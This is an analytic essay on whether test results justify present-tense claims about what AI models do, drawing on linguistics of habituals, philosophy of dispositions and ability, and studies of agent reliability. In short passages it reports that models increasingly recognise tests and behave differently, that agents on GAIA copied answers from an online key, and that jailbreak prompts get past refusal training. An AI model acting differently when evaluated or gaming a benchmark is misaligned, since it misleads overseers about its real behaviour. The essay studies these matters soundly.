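# Whether a model's extrapolated capabilities justify saying what it does now

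## What is being claimed when we say a model does something

People who build, sell and regulate AI models mostly describe them in the simple present tense, saying that a model writes code, translates Tamil or adds. The evidence for such a sentence is usually a score from a finite set of trials, with the questions asked in one way and under a time limit. The sentence is an inference from that score, and people who agree about every number in a test can still disagree about whether the inference is sound. The dispute draws on linguistics for what such sentences mean, on philosophy for what it takes to have an ability, and on the practice of testing models.

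A small case brings it out. Suppose a tester gives a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives) 100 additions of two-digit numbers, and it gets 95 right. The tester could then write any of these:

- It answered 95 of these 100 sums correctly.
- It can add.
- It adds.
- It would add longer numbers.
- Its successor will add them.

The first claim only records what happened in the test, so it needs no further argument. The others all go further, and statistics can justify part of what they add. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. If the tester drew the 100 at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate over all 8,100 runs from about 89% to 98%. That is decent evidence about untested sums in the same range, provided the tester asks them in the same way, but not about three-digit sums.

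It also doesn't show which sums fail. In 360 of the 8,100 pairs, or 4.4%, a carry from the units column turns a nine in the tens column into a ten, as in 47 + 56. A model that failed all of those and only those would score about 95 out of 100. A model that handles carries well but makes random errors in about 5% of sums would get the same score. Many people would say that the second model adds but would hesitate to say so of the first.

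### What the simple present commits a speaker to

Carlson's *Generics, habituals, and iteratives* distinguishes episodic sentences, which describe particular events ("Mary ate oatmeal this morning"), from habitual sentences, which express a regularity ("Mary eats oatmeal for breakfast"). Generic sentences such as "birds fly" are closely related, and their subject is a kind of thing. The word "habitual" is a bit misleading, because linguists also use it for sentences about dispositions (glass breaks easily), the rules of a game (bishops move diagonally) and functions (what soap is for).

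So a habitual sentence does not have to be based on past episodes. "This machine crushes oranges" can be true of a machine still in its box. Bertinetto and Lenci similarly observe that a speaker may say "This engine vibrates" of an engine that nobody has switched on yet.

Some languages mark the difference in the verb. For *Two paths to habituality*, Cable (2022) interviewed eight elders who speak Tlingit, a language of Alaska and neighbouring parts of Canada. He described a new, unused coffee machine of a make that everyone agrees makes great coffee. The elders accepted a plain present-type verb form for "this machine makes very sweet coffee" but rejected the special habitual form. One elder said of the habitual form, "That means that you've used it." Linguists have reported similar judgments for African American English, Czech and Hebrew. The English simple present covers both meanings,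 which is partly why "the model adds" can pass for a track record when the speaker has only a design or a hope to go on.

Menéndez-Benito (2007), in *Habituals and Dispositionals*, discusses whether the unused-machine reading just contains an unspoken "can". Two examples suggest that it does. "This program parses complicated sentences" seems to mean much the same as "This program can parse complicated sentences", and "This car goes 200 kph" can be true of a car that nobody has ever driven. Her counterexample is a boy with a history of breathing trouble who wants to take up the trombone, which he has never touched. His doctor examines him and says that he can definitely play the trombone, but could not say that he plays it.

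"Can" has several senses, and the differences matter for models. Menéndez-Benito borrows from the linguist Angelika Kratzer three situations in which someone might say "I cannot play the trombone": she never learned, she has asthma, or her trombone was lost when a ship sank. A model may likewise fail at a sum because its training never covered addition, because something interferes while it runs, or because the calculator is missing. Saying only that a model can or can't do something does not distinguish these cases.

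Theories disagree about what a sentence in the simple present requires to be true, if not past episodes. Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, sorts them into two camps. Inductivists hold that such a sentence is true when enough of the relevant instances fit it, but it is hard to say how many are enough. "Primary school teachers are female" sounds false although most of them are, and "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" sounds true although few of them do. One repair is to count only normal instances, or instances in the most normal possible circumstances. That would exclude the five wrong sums as abnormal. But as Cohen points out, these theories have no independent definition of "normal", and the dispute here is about what counts as normal.

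The other camp holds that the sentence states a rule in force. Cohen retells Carlson's example of a supermarket manager who raises the price of bananas from 49 cents a pound to a dollar. It is immediately true that bananas sell for a dollar, though every banana so far has sold for less. Critics, including Cohen, reply that incompetent cashiers might go on charging 49 cents, and on one reading bananas would then still sell for 49 cents. The sentence "our assistant handles refunds" on a product page has the same two readings. On launch day, it may be true as a statement of the assistant's job but false as a description of what happens to refunds.

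Cohen's own proposal treats the sentence as a judgment of probability. He allows a relative reading, on which "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" is true because a Frenchman is more likely to eat it than an arbitrary person is. On that reading, "this model solves olympiad problems" could be true of a model that fails most of them, provided that other models fail more. Cohen also requires the regularity to hold in every psychologically salient part of the domain. If carrying is a salient way to divide up sums, a model that fails whenever a carry runs through a nine does not add two-digit numbers, though it usually gets them right. This fits the hesitation over the first model above, and it means that a single percentage isn't enough to decide whether a habitual claim is true.

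The theories mostly agree that the regularity must not be an accident. Carlson imagines a tiny town whose residents all chew sugarless gum, each unaware of the others. Anyone who accepts "residents of this town chew sugarless gum" is committed to thinking that something explains the pattern, and that a newcomer would probably come to chew it too. For the model, the matching commitment is that it would probably have got other sums right if the tester had picked those. This would be false of a model that had only memorised the 95 answers. Carlson says it has proved extremely difficult to quantify how many exceptions such a sentence allows.

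### Terms

A *disposition* is a property that a thing has because of what it would do in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "ability", "capability", "tendency" and "capacity" as rough synonyms for it. Philosophers long tried to analyse dispositions through "if" sentences, so that a fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it. *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions* (2001) argued that no analysis of that form works and offered a "Habitual Account" instead. *Natural Kinds and Dispositions* (Rooij and Schulz, 2021) builds on this account and on the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that a thing has a disposition when it belongs to a kind whose members show the behaviour. That is a natural way to understand the unused coffee machine, which we judge by what others of its make do. The case is stronger for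 copies of a language model, because they share exactly the same weights (the numbers that training fixes), and a test of one copy is good evidence about another. A later model has different weights, and it is unclear how far it belongs to the same kind.

The word "disposition" covers both *capability*, what a model can do, and *propensity*, what it tends to do in the conditions it meets. A model might add correctly whenever someone tells it to work column by column, but usually answer without working through the steps and get the sum wrong. It then has the capability to add correctly but lacks the propensity, and most of its users will see wrong answers.

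*Competence* is an underlying ability, and *performance* is its expression on a particular occasion, under particular limits. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. It also gives the example of a model that assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one but cannot produce an answer in the required format.

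The *background conditions* of a test are everything in it besides the question and the model: the prompt, the tools, the time allowed, and the method for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Users also always meet a model under some such conditions, as part of a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its limits, its safeguards and its *harness*, the software that manages its context, tools and retries. The difference between the model and the system can be large. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which models failed to coordinate with each other until a harness added explicit steps for reasoning and verification, after which play was reasonable. Saying "the model plays Hanabi" on the basis of that result names the wrong subject, because the result belongs to the model and the harness together.

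### Idealisation and extrapolation

To *idealise* is to describe a system as if some real limit or disturbance were absent. Physicists do this when they calculate the fall of a ball while ignoring the air. To *extrapolate* is to infer behaviour outside the tested range from behaviour inside it. For example, a student might hang weights of 1 to 5 newtons on a spring, find that the stretch increases linearly with the weight, and use that to predict the stretch under 50 newtons.

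Extrapolations about a falling object and a stretched spring go wrong in different ways. Air is a known disturbance, so an experimenter can pump out more and more of it and watch whether the fall approaches the one calculated without air. The spring may bend out of shape somewhere above 5 newtons, and measurements up to 5 newtons may not be enough to tell where.

In the addition test, suppose that the model writes out its working and that a length limit cut off three of the five wrong answers halfway. A tester who credits the model with those three sums is idealising, while one who concludes from the 95 correct answers that the model adds twenty-digit numbers is extrapolating. People often combine the two in a single claim ("it would add twenty-digit numbers if it had room for the working"), and each part then needs separate support. Rerunning the cut-off sums with a higher limit would test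 only the idealisation, because testing the extrapolation requires longer sums.

Extrapolation can succeed, and Newton's laws are the standard example. Van Duijn and colleagues compare them with an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted trajectories accurately, but the models' implicit force laws did not carry over well to new physics tasks. Within the observed range, Newton's laws and these models looked about equally accurate.

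### Five steps away from the evidence

Claims about models leave their evidence behind by different amounts. In order of distance, with the adding model as the example:

1. *Untested inputs.* The test did not include 38 + 25, and someone says that the model will get it right.
2. *Longer tasks.* Someone says that it adds twenty-digit numbers.
3. *Better conditions.* Someone says that it gets every sum right, meaning with a calculator, or with ten attempts and a program that picks out the correct one.
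4. *Further training.* Someone says that it has the ability to add in base 9, because a few thousand worked examples would bring it out.
5. *Successor models.* Someone says that the next model in the series will add numbers of any length, since each one so far has managed longer numbers than the last.

Even a small extrapolation from tested cases can be wrong. McCoy and colleagues (2024), as reported by van Duijn and colleagues, had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. A tester who had used only likely sentences and assumed the same accuracy on unlikely ones would have greatly overestimated it. Later reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still varies with how probable the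 answer is as text.

The order reflects how much changes from the tested setup. With untested inputs, only the question changes, and with longer tasks, the question also falls outside the tested range. Better conditions change the model's surroundings, further training changes its weights, and a successor is a different model. This is not an order of likelihood. It may be more likely that next year's model will add twenty-digit numbers than that this year's model does so without a calculator. But the first claim is a forecast, and however confident we are in it, it doesn't describe the model people are using now. Similarly, the doctor in the trombone example may be quite sure that the boy would learn to play, even though he doesn't play now.

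People tend to hold one of four views about what counts as a model doing something. The strictest limits claims to behaviour the system has demonstrated in trials. Others hold that a model has a capability if it succeeds under suitable conditions, whether or not its users ever supply them, an idea philosophers have analysed formally. A third group borrows the distinction between competence and performance, and sets some errors aside as the effect of limits on an ability the model has. A fourth group holds that a model adds if the process that produces its answers is addition. The third group's practice of setting errors aside runs into Saul Kripke's old puzzle about "quus", a rival to "plus" that agrees with it on every sum anyone has yet worked out.

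## The view that only demonstrated behaviour counts

On the strictest view, a sentence about what a system does should rest on trials of that system, in the configuration people use and on the kind of task they bring to it. A company that writes "our assistant handles refunds" should have tested the assistant it sells, with its actual harness and limits, on the sort of refund requests that customers send. Trials of a similar model, or of the same model with a larger budget, don't count. Advertising law often requires sellers to have comparable evidence. Of the five steps away from the evidence, the strict view allows only the step to untested inputs, and only if they are of a kind already tested.

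### Early successes and hopeful names

Much of the view's appeal comes from the history of AI. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated some sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words, and one of the organisers predicted that machine translation might be achieved within three to five years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, became its best-known critic. He pointed out that a program has to know that a box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen to translate "the box was in the pen", and nothing in the early successes suggested how a program would come to know such things.

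Bar-Hillel thought AI researchers in general were treating partial success as a first step towards complete success. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and feeling sure that one will reach the sky by continuing. The climber does gain height, but can't infer from that how high the hill goes.

Programs did eventually learn to translate, decades later and by other methods, and today's language models easily handle the example of the box and the pen. But there was little evidence for the 1954 prediction when it was made. Dreyfus also doubted that AI was possible at all, and the first-step fallacy doesn't support that doubt. Early success may not show that further progress will follow, but that doesn't mean further progress is impossible.

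In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about researchers naming programs after what they hoped the programs would do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands, which is what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that it implements some part of understanding. He thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

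*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about "cognitive computing", which it says is used loosely for almost any system that can interact with people. McDermott's renaming test also works on product descriptions. If a company calls a setting "deep reasoning", we can call it "setting B" and ask what trial results would lead us to say that setting B reasons deeply.

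### Reliability from one run to the next

A system that has demonstrated a task may still not do it reliably. Suppose an assistant processes a refund correctly in 90% of runs. If its failures are independent, the chance of eight correct refunds in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. On the strict view, the failed runs are as much a part of what the assistant does as the successful ones. The linguist Roni Katzir has similarly objected to excusing language models' errors as slips.

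The average alone does not show how the failures are distributed. A second assistant might always succeed on nine-tenths of requests and always fail on the rest. Its average is also 90%, and it also has about a 43% chance of getting eight randomly chosen requests right. But if we pick one request at random and send it eight times, the second assistant has a 90% chance of getting all eight right, compared with about 43% for the first. Its owner can also find out which requests fail and pass those to a person.

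Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure differences of this sort. They tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks:

- GAIA, with 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.
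- τ-bench, with 26 airline cases in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database of bookings.

Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its answer after it had finished.

They score consistency of outcome by taking the share *p* of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome and 0.36 if one differs. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, gives scores between 0.55 and 0.87. For comparison, an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt would average about 0.71. The preprint reported a lower range, 30%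 to 75%, because its formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

An agent can score high for consistency by failing repeatedly. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 16.7% of the time, scored 0.80 mostly for this reason.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score (an average of consistency, robustness and predictability) ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. That contrast depends partly on the scales, because even poor agents can score fairly high on reliability by failing consistently. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score and the worst falls 0.31 short, which is not such a small difference.

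In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to stay linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The results for reworded instructions are easier to interpret and support the strict view more directly. When testers changed the wording of an instruction but not its meaning, agents kept on average between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, according to the tracker. So for some agents, whether "it does this task" was true depended partly on how the tester phrased the request.

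How much this matters depends on how the agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable working on its own. That success rate could justify saying that the agent drafts refunds, but not that it handles them.

### Tests and use

Psychologists use the term *ecological validity* for how well a test's conditions match those in which people actually act. The match is often poor for AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be after release. Benchmarks often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of what makes real tasks hard, such as unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

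The report also finds that models increasingly recognise when a task is a test, and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. This complicates the strict view, because a tester could copy the deployed configuration exactly and still not see the behaviour that users see. Field-testing, where evaluators study a system in real use, comes closer to meeting the view's standard.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives AI agents real bug reports from open-source projects and runs automated tests on the code they write. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of some of these projects to review pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

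This study shows that "passes the tests" and "fixes bugs to the maintainers' satisfaction" are different claims, and that evidence for one was only moderate evidence for the other. It doesn't show that the agents couldn't have produced acceptable code, because they had no chance to revise it after criticism, unlike human contributors.

Tests can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with realism. Princeton University's team found many cases in which an agent working on GAIA went straight to an online copy of the answers, a loophole the team has since tried to close. Such a success demonstrates only that the agent can look up an answer key. In τ-bench, an agent could do a task properly and still fail it. Earlier research had found mistakes, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

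### A demonstration is also a sample

The strict view has its own problem, because no finite set of trials fully demonstrates what a system does. Taken literally, the view allows the tester in the addition example to say only that the model got 95 particular sums right that day. But someone buying an assistant to handle refunds wants to know how it will handle future requests. To tell them anything about that, a defender of the strict view has to extrapolate too, and so can't reject the other views merely because they extrapolate.

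Testers also need many more trials when failure would do serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen runs with no failures, and about 300,000 to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. By the same standard, an agent that passed all 26 of the τ-bench cases on one attempt each could still have a failure rate of nearly 11%.

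### When caution misleads

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that it is a mistake to treat the strict view as the safe choice. People often do so because they think saying too little about a system does less harm than saying too much. His main example is a 2017 experiment in which researchers altered the passages in a reading test to fool models but not people. The best model's score dropped from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet a prominent 2020 paper still cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

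Bowman also took a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one set of commonsense puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of much the same design scored 96%. Research still lags behind new releases. When Princeton's team published its final results, Anthropic had already released a model that the team had not had time to test.

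He argues that this does harm in two ways. A company that can see a system working will not listen to researchers who say that it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased. And people who believe that current systems are weak will prepare badly for stronger ones. Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry about the evaluation gap, warning that tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

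I don't think these examples count against the strict view when people apply it evenly. Saying that today's models fail because a 2017 model failed is extrapolating to successor models, which the view rules out. Bowman asks that negative claims meet the same standards of evidence as positive ones. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it.

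Someone who holds the strict view has to avoid going from "no one has shown that the model adds three-digit numbers" to "the model doesn't add three-digit numbers". The second claim needs trials in which the model fails, not just a lack of trials.

### Conditions like those sampled

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that the strict view allows extrapolation, but only to conditions like those sampled. If a tester draws requests at random from the ones customers send and runs them through the deployed system, she can calculate how far off her estimate is likely to be. She can't do that from the same sample for longer tasks, a larger budget or next year's model without some further assumption about how the system works. Defenders of the strict view want that assumption tested before anyone puts the claim in the present tense.

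This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on what "like" means. Two requests with the same meaning look alike to most of us, but some agents did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. GPT-4 also decoded messages much less accurately when the hidden sentence was improbable. We often learn which differences matter only by varying them.

Engineers in older fields handle this by specifying the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. This requires an agreed meaning of "failure" and a known distribution of demands on the system. Agents currently have neither. They encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software around them keeps changing. A tester can still state which conditions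 she varied, limit her claims to what the results cover, and repeat the trials after an update, but she will still be partly guessing what kinds of tasks people bring.

Three of the adding model's wrong answers came from a length limit that cut off its working. On the strict view, the system with that limit fails those sums, which is true and is what its users need to know. But if the company doubled the limit, someone who holds this view could conclude nothing about how the model would do on those sums until they were rerun, even if the unfinished working was correct as far as it went.

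## The view that a capability is success under suitable conditions

Suppose the tester doubles the length limit and reruns the three sums that the old limit had cut off, and the model gets them right. Many people would then say that the model could do those sums all along and the limit had stopped it from finishing. On their view, a model has a capability if it succeeds under suitable conditions.

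In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin develop a precise version of this view. They ask what must hold for a sentence of the form "this model is able to do X" to be true.

### What goes into a test

To check such a sentence, we first have to decide what counts as doing X. For two-digit addition, a *query* is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the *success condition* is that the output matches their sum. The query doesn't include the wording, so "What is 23 + 34?" and "Add 34 to 23" are different inputs that carry the same query. The wording belongs to the background conditions, along with everything else around the network, though Harding and Sharadin admit that where to draw this line is largely a matter of convention.

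Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict on it is right. The background conditions include the lighting and how long he gets to look. If the tester only has vases from the Yuan dynasty, the results are evidence about Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are similar. Benchmarks often have a similar fault. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports that researchers analysed a number of benchmarks and found that they often test abilities they weren't designed to test.

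According to Harding and Sharadin, people who build and test models usually take a model to be able to do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X across queries. This is why a tester who gets poor results from one prompt will normally try another before concluding that the model can't do the task.

Harding and Sharadin think that any account of capability should meet three requirements:

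- *Reliability.* The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability.
- *Competence apart from performance.* A model can keep a capability while failing to show it, and a better method of testing may bring it out.
- *Non-coincidence.* Success by accident is not evidence of a capability.

To show why reliability matters, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM will respond to "23 + 34" with "57" and then stop about once in ten billion attempts. So it is possible for UNIFORM to answer this or any other question correctly, but it would be silly to say that it is able to. The reliability we should require depends on the capability. For example, a company worried about hate speech may care if its model produces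 it in even a single situation.

We already apply the second requirement to people. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to judge vases when someone dims the lights. For models, finding better conditions is called *elicitation*. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt often raises a model's score, and "jailbreak" prompts get models to answer requests that they normally refuse. It seems natural to say that these prompts change what the model does but not its capabilities.

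The usual understanding meets both of these requirements, but it fails the third.

### Right answers without addition

Harding and Sharadin describe two short exchanges. In one, the user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. In the other, the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and then asks the same question. Both times the model answers 57, which is correct, but neither answer suggests that it can add.

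Requiring reliability does not solve this problem. It rules out a model that always outputs 57, since that model will get most sums wrong. But a tester could put the right number into every prompt, using "output 57" for 23 + 34 and "output 81" for 45 + 36. The tester would be doing all the adding, yet the model would succeed on every query and so, by the usual understanding, be able to add.

Coincidences also occur without anyone arranging them. McCoy and colleagues (2019), whose work Harding and Sharadin discuss, found that Google's BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another by relying heavily on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did much worse on examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause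 and effect, so its score on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

### Counting only the attempts

The repair that Harding and Sharadin propose is to ask how often a model succeeds when it *tries*. Write S(*q*, *B*) for "the model succeeds on query *q* under background conditions *B*", and T(*q*, *B*) for "its output there is best explained by its being directed at doing X". The usual understanding and their analysis then differ in one place:

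- Usual understanding: the model is able to do X if and only if there is some *B* such that, reliably across queries, S(*q*, *B*).
- Harding and Sharadin: the model is able to do X if and only if there is some *B* such that, reliably across queries, if T(*q*, *B*) then S(*q*, *B*).

They call T "trying" for convenience, but their analysis doesn't depend on models having intentions. It depends on which explanation of an output best predicts what the model would have produced if things had been slightly different. They suggest a behavioural test, in which an output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester alters something in the input that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't.

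Changing 23 to 24 in an addition problem changes the correct answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" does not. A model instructed to output 57 still answers 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24, so its answer wasn't an attempt to add. A model instructed to pick a random number may change its answer when the tester only rewords the question, so that answer wasn't an attempt to add either.

Wrong answers can pass the test. Suppose a model gives 93 for 47 + 56 because it dropped the carry. If it gives 94 for 48 + 56, and still gives 93 for the original sum when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+", then 93 was a failed attempt at addition. An answer of "about 100" to both sums would fail the test, so a tester following this method would leave it out.

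Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be nothing harmless to vary. It is also unclear how much a tester has to reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. In such cases, they think researchers may need to look at what happens inside the model.

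### The protocol applied to 100 additions

Harding and Sharadin turn their analysis into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as success and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the queries under each set.
4. Check every output with a test for trying that was fixed beforehand, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. If under some set of conditions the model reliably succeeds on what remains, it has the capability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

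In an invented example, a tester gives the adding model the same 100 two-digit sums twice, first with a plain prompt ("What is 23 + 34?") and then with an instruction to work step by step.

| | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sums asked | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs that count as attempts | 85 | 96 |
| Correct attempts | 68 | 94 |
| Success rate among attempts | 80% | 98% |

If 98% is reliable enough, then under the protocol the model can add two-digit numbers. The 80% under the plain prompt doesn't count against this, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. But a tester who used only the plain prompt and required 95% could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model can't add. However many prompts fail, a tester can't quite establish that a model is unable to do something, because the next prompt might work.

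Between the columns, the model attempted more of the sums and got a larger share of its attempts right. Harding and Sharadin would attribute the first change to the worked examples in the prompt, which they think help a model to try the intended task, and the second to step-by-step prompting, which they think raises its chance of success once it is trying. The verdict here depends on the second change, though the extra attempts make the evidence a little stronger. A model that attempted only five of the 100 sums and got all five right would have a perfect success rate, but Harding and Sharadin warn against concluding much from so narrow a range.

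Suppose a company builds this model into a product where users type two numbers into boxes, and the software always sends the plain prompt. The relevant ability is then what Harding and Sharadin call *deployment-specific*. The tester assesses it using the kinds of sums that users will enter, and holds fixed whatever the company holds fixed. That includes the prompt, so the 98% is irrelevant. At 80%, the product falls short of a 95% standard and so lacks the ability to add, even though the model inside it has that ability.

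The philosopher Simon Kittle borrows an example from Ann Whittle in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. We can say without contradiction that Ben is able to swim but isn't able to save the child. A customer who asks whether the product can add is asking what it can do in its present situation, as we would be if we asked whether Ben can save the child.

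A person or model can also have a deployment-specific ability without the general one. If Kevin has simply memorised a large number of vases, he lacks the general ability to spot Ming forgeries, but he might do the job perfectly well for an auctioneer who only handles vases he has seen. Similarly, a model that has memorised answers has a deployment-specific ability wherever users never ask it anything new.

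### Older arguments about "if" and "can"

In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that "can" contains a hidden "if", so that someone could have done a thing, in the sense that matters for free will, if she would have done it had she chosen to. Later philosophers replaced choosing with trying. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) explains why most of them had given up on the idea by the early 1970s.

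An example by Keith Lehrer did much to weaken the view that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In Kittle's version, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry would get a piece if he tried to take one, but a pathological aversion to red candy makes him unable to try, so he can't take one.

Harding and Sharadin consider a similar problem for models. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and so far people have usually found prompts that get past the training. If the training were so effective that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most of us would say that the training had removed the ability.

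*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) proposes an amendment to avoid this problem. On its account, John can swim across a river if some action is *practically available* to him and he would swim across if he tried to do it. If Larry is phobic enough, taking the candy is not available to him, so he can't take it. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this amendment. For a language model, they would measure how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it.

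Kittle replies that this only moves the problem to the ability to try. On these theories, trying to do something is just acting under another description. Once we say which actions someone is able to try, we have already said what she is able to do, and the "if" adds nothing. He also thinks the amendment gets some cases wrong. For example, Larry might not know about his phobia, and could sensibly decide to take a candy before finding that he couldn't try.

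This is a serious objection to a general theory of ability, but it has less force against Harding and Sharadin, who don't claim to have one. In their account, trying is a pattern in a model's outputs, and availability is a probability. A tester can estimate both without first knowing what the model is able to do. They still need to say how probable an attempt must be to count as available, since it isn't obvious whether one with a one-in-a-billion chance does.

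A separate line of argument began with dispositions. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but current wouldn't flow if a conductor touched it. Schrenk (2010) retells the case in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*. Philosophers call such a device a *fink*. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes the reverse case, in which a sorcerer would turn a tough plastic cup brittle just as someone struck it, so the cup would break if struck even though it isn't fragile.

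Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepted that such cases refute the simple "if" analysis. He repaired it by asking what the thing would do if it kept its present inner nature long enough to respond. The same repair makes sense for models. Suppose a chat service swaps in a specially trained copy of its model whenever a user types a plus sign. A tester will see good addition, but this doesn't show that the original model can add. To find that out, the tester has to keep the same weights throughout.

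A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect without changing the object itself, unlike a fink. For example, a glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, even though the wrap keeps it from breaking. Michael Fara used masks to build an account of abilities. Pruss (2013) summarises it in *The dispositional account of ability, the Principle of Alternate Possibility and compatibilism* as the view that a person is able to do something in certain circumstances if she has a disposition to do it when she tries in those circumstances. On this account, a person whose disposition is masked still has the ability, because she still has the disposition.

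Harding and Sharadin apply this to content filters, which stop a model's harmful outputs from reaching users. If a filter worked perfectly, the model and filter together would be unable to produce harmful text. The model would still have its general ability, and anyone who ran it without the filter would see this.

### Whether a prompt can do the work

The main worry about the view is that "there are some conditions" is too weak a requirement. With enough freedom in choosing the prompt, a tester could make almost any model look capable. Harding and Sharadin think that counting only attempts solves this problem, but that seems only partly right.

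A tester might put the right answer into every prompt. For 23 + 34, the prompt includes "Hint: the answer is 57". When the tester changes 23 to 24 and generates the prompt again, the hint and the output both change to 58. When the tester rewords the question, the output stays the same. The model appears to be trying to add, even if it is only copying the hint. To detect the copying, the tester has to change the hint without changing the question and see whether the output follows the hint. Harding and Sharadin recommend this kind of check, but their test can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of.

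Suppose, instead, that the prompt explains how to carry and includes a table of all the one-digit sums. A model that follows these instructions will pass every version of the test, and it should, because its answers depend on the numbers in the question. But it is less clear that the model could add before it read the prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "He can understand French" from "He can understand French (provided he takes classes)" and "He can understand French now that he's sobered up". A prompt that says only "work step by step" is more like sobering up, because it contains nothing about addition, while the prompt with the table is more like taking a class.

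Harding and Sharadin's analysis treats both prompts as background conditions and gives the same verdict on each. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask how much of the prompt would be useless for any other task. Step-by-step instructions would help with many kinds of problem, but a table of sums wouldn't help with translation. Many prompts will fall in between, and for these, reporting what the prompt contained is more informative than arguing over whether the model "really" had the ability.

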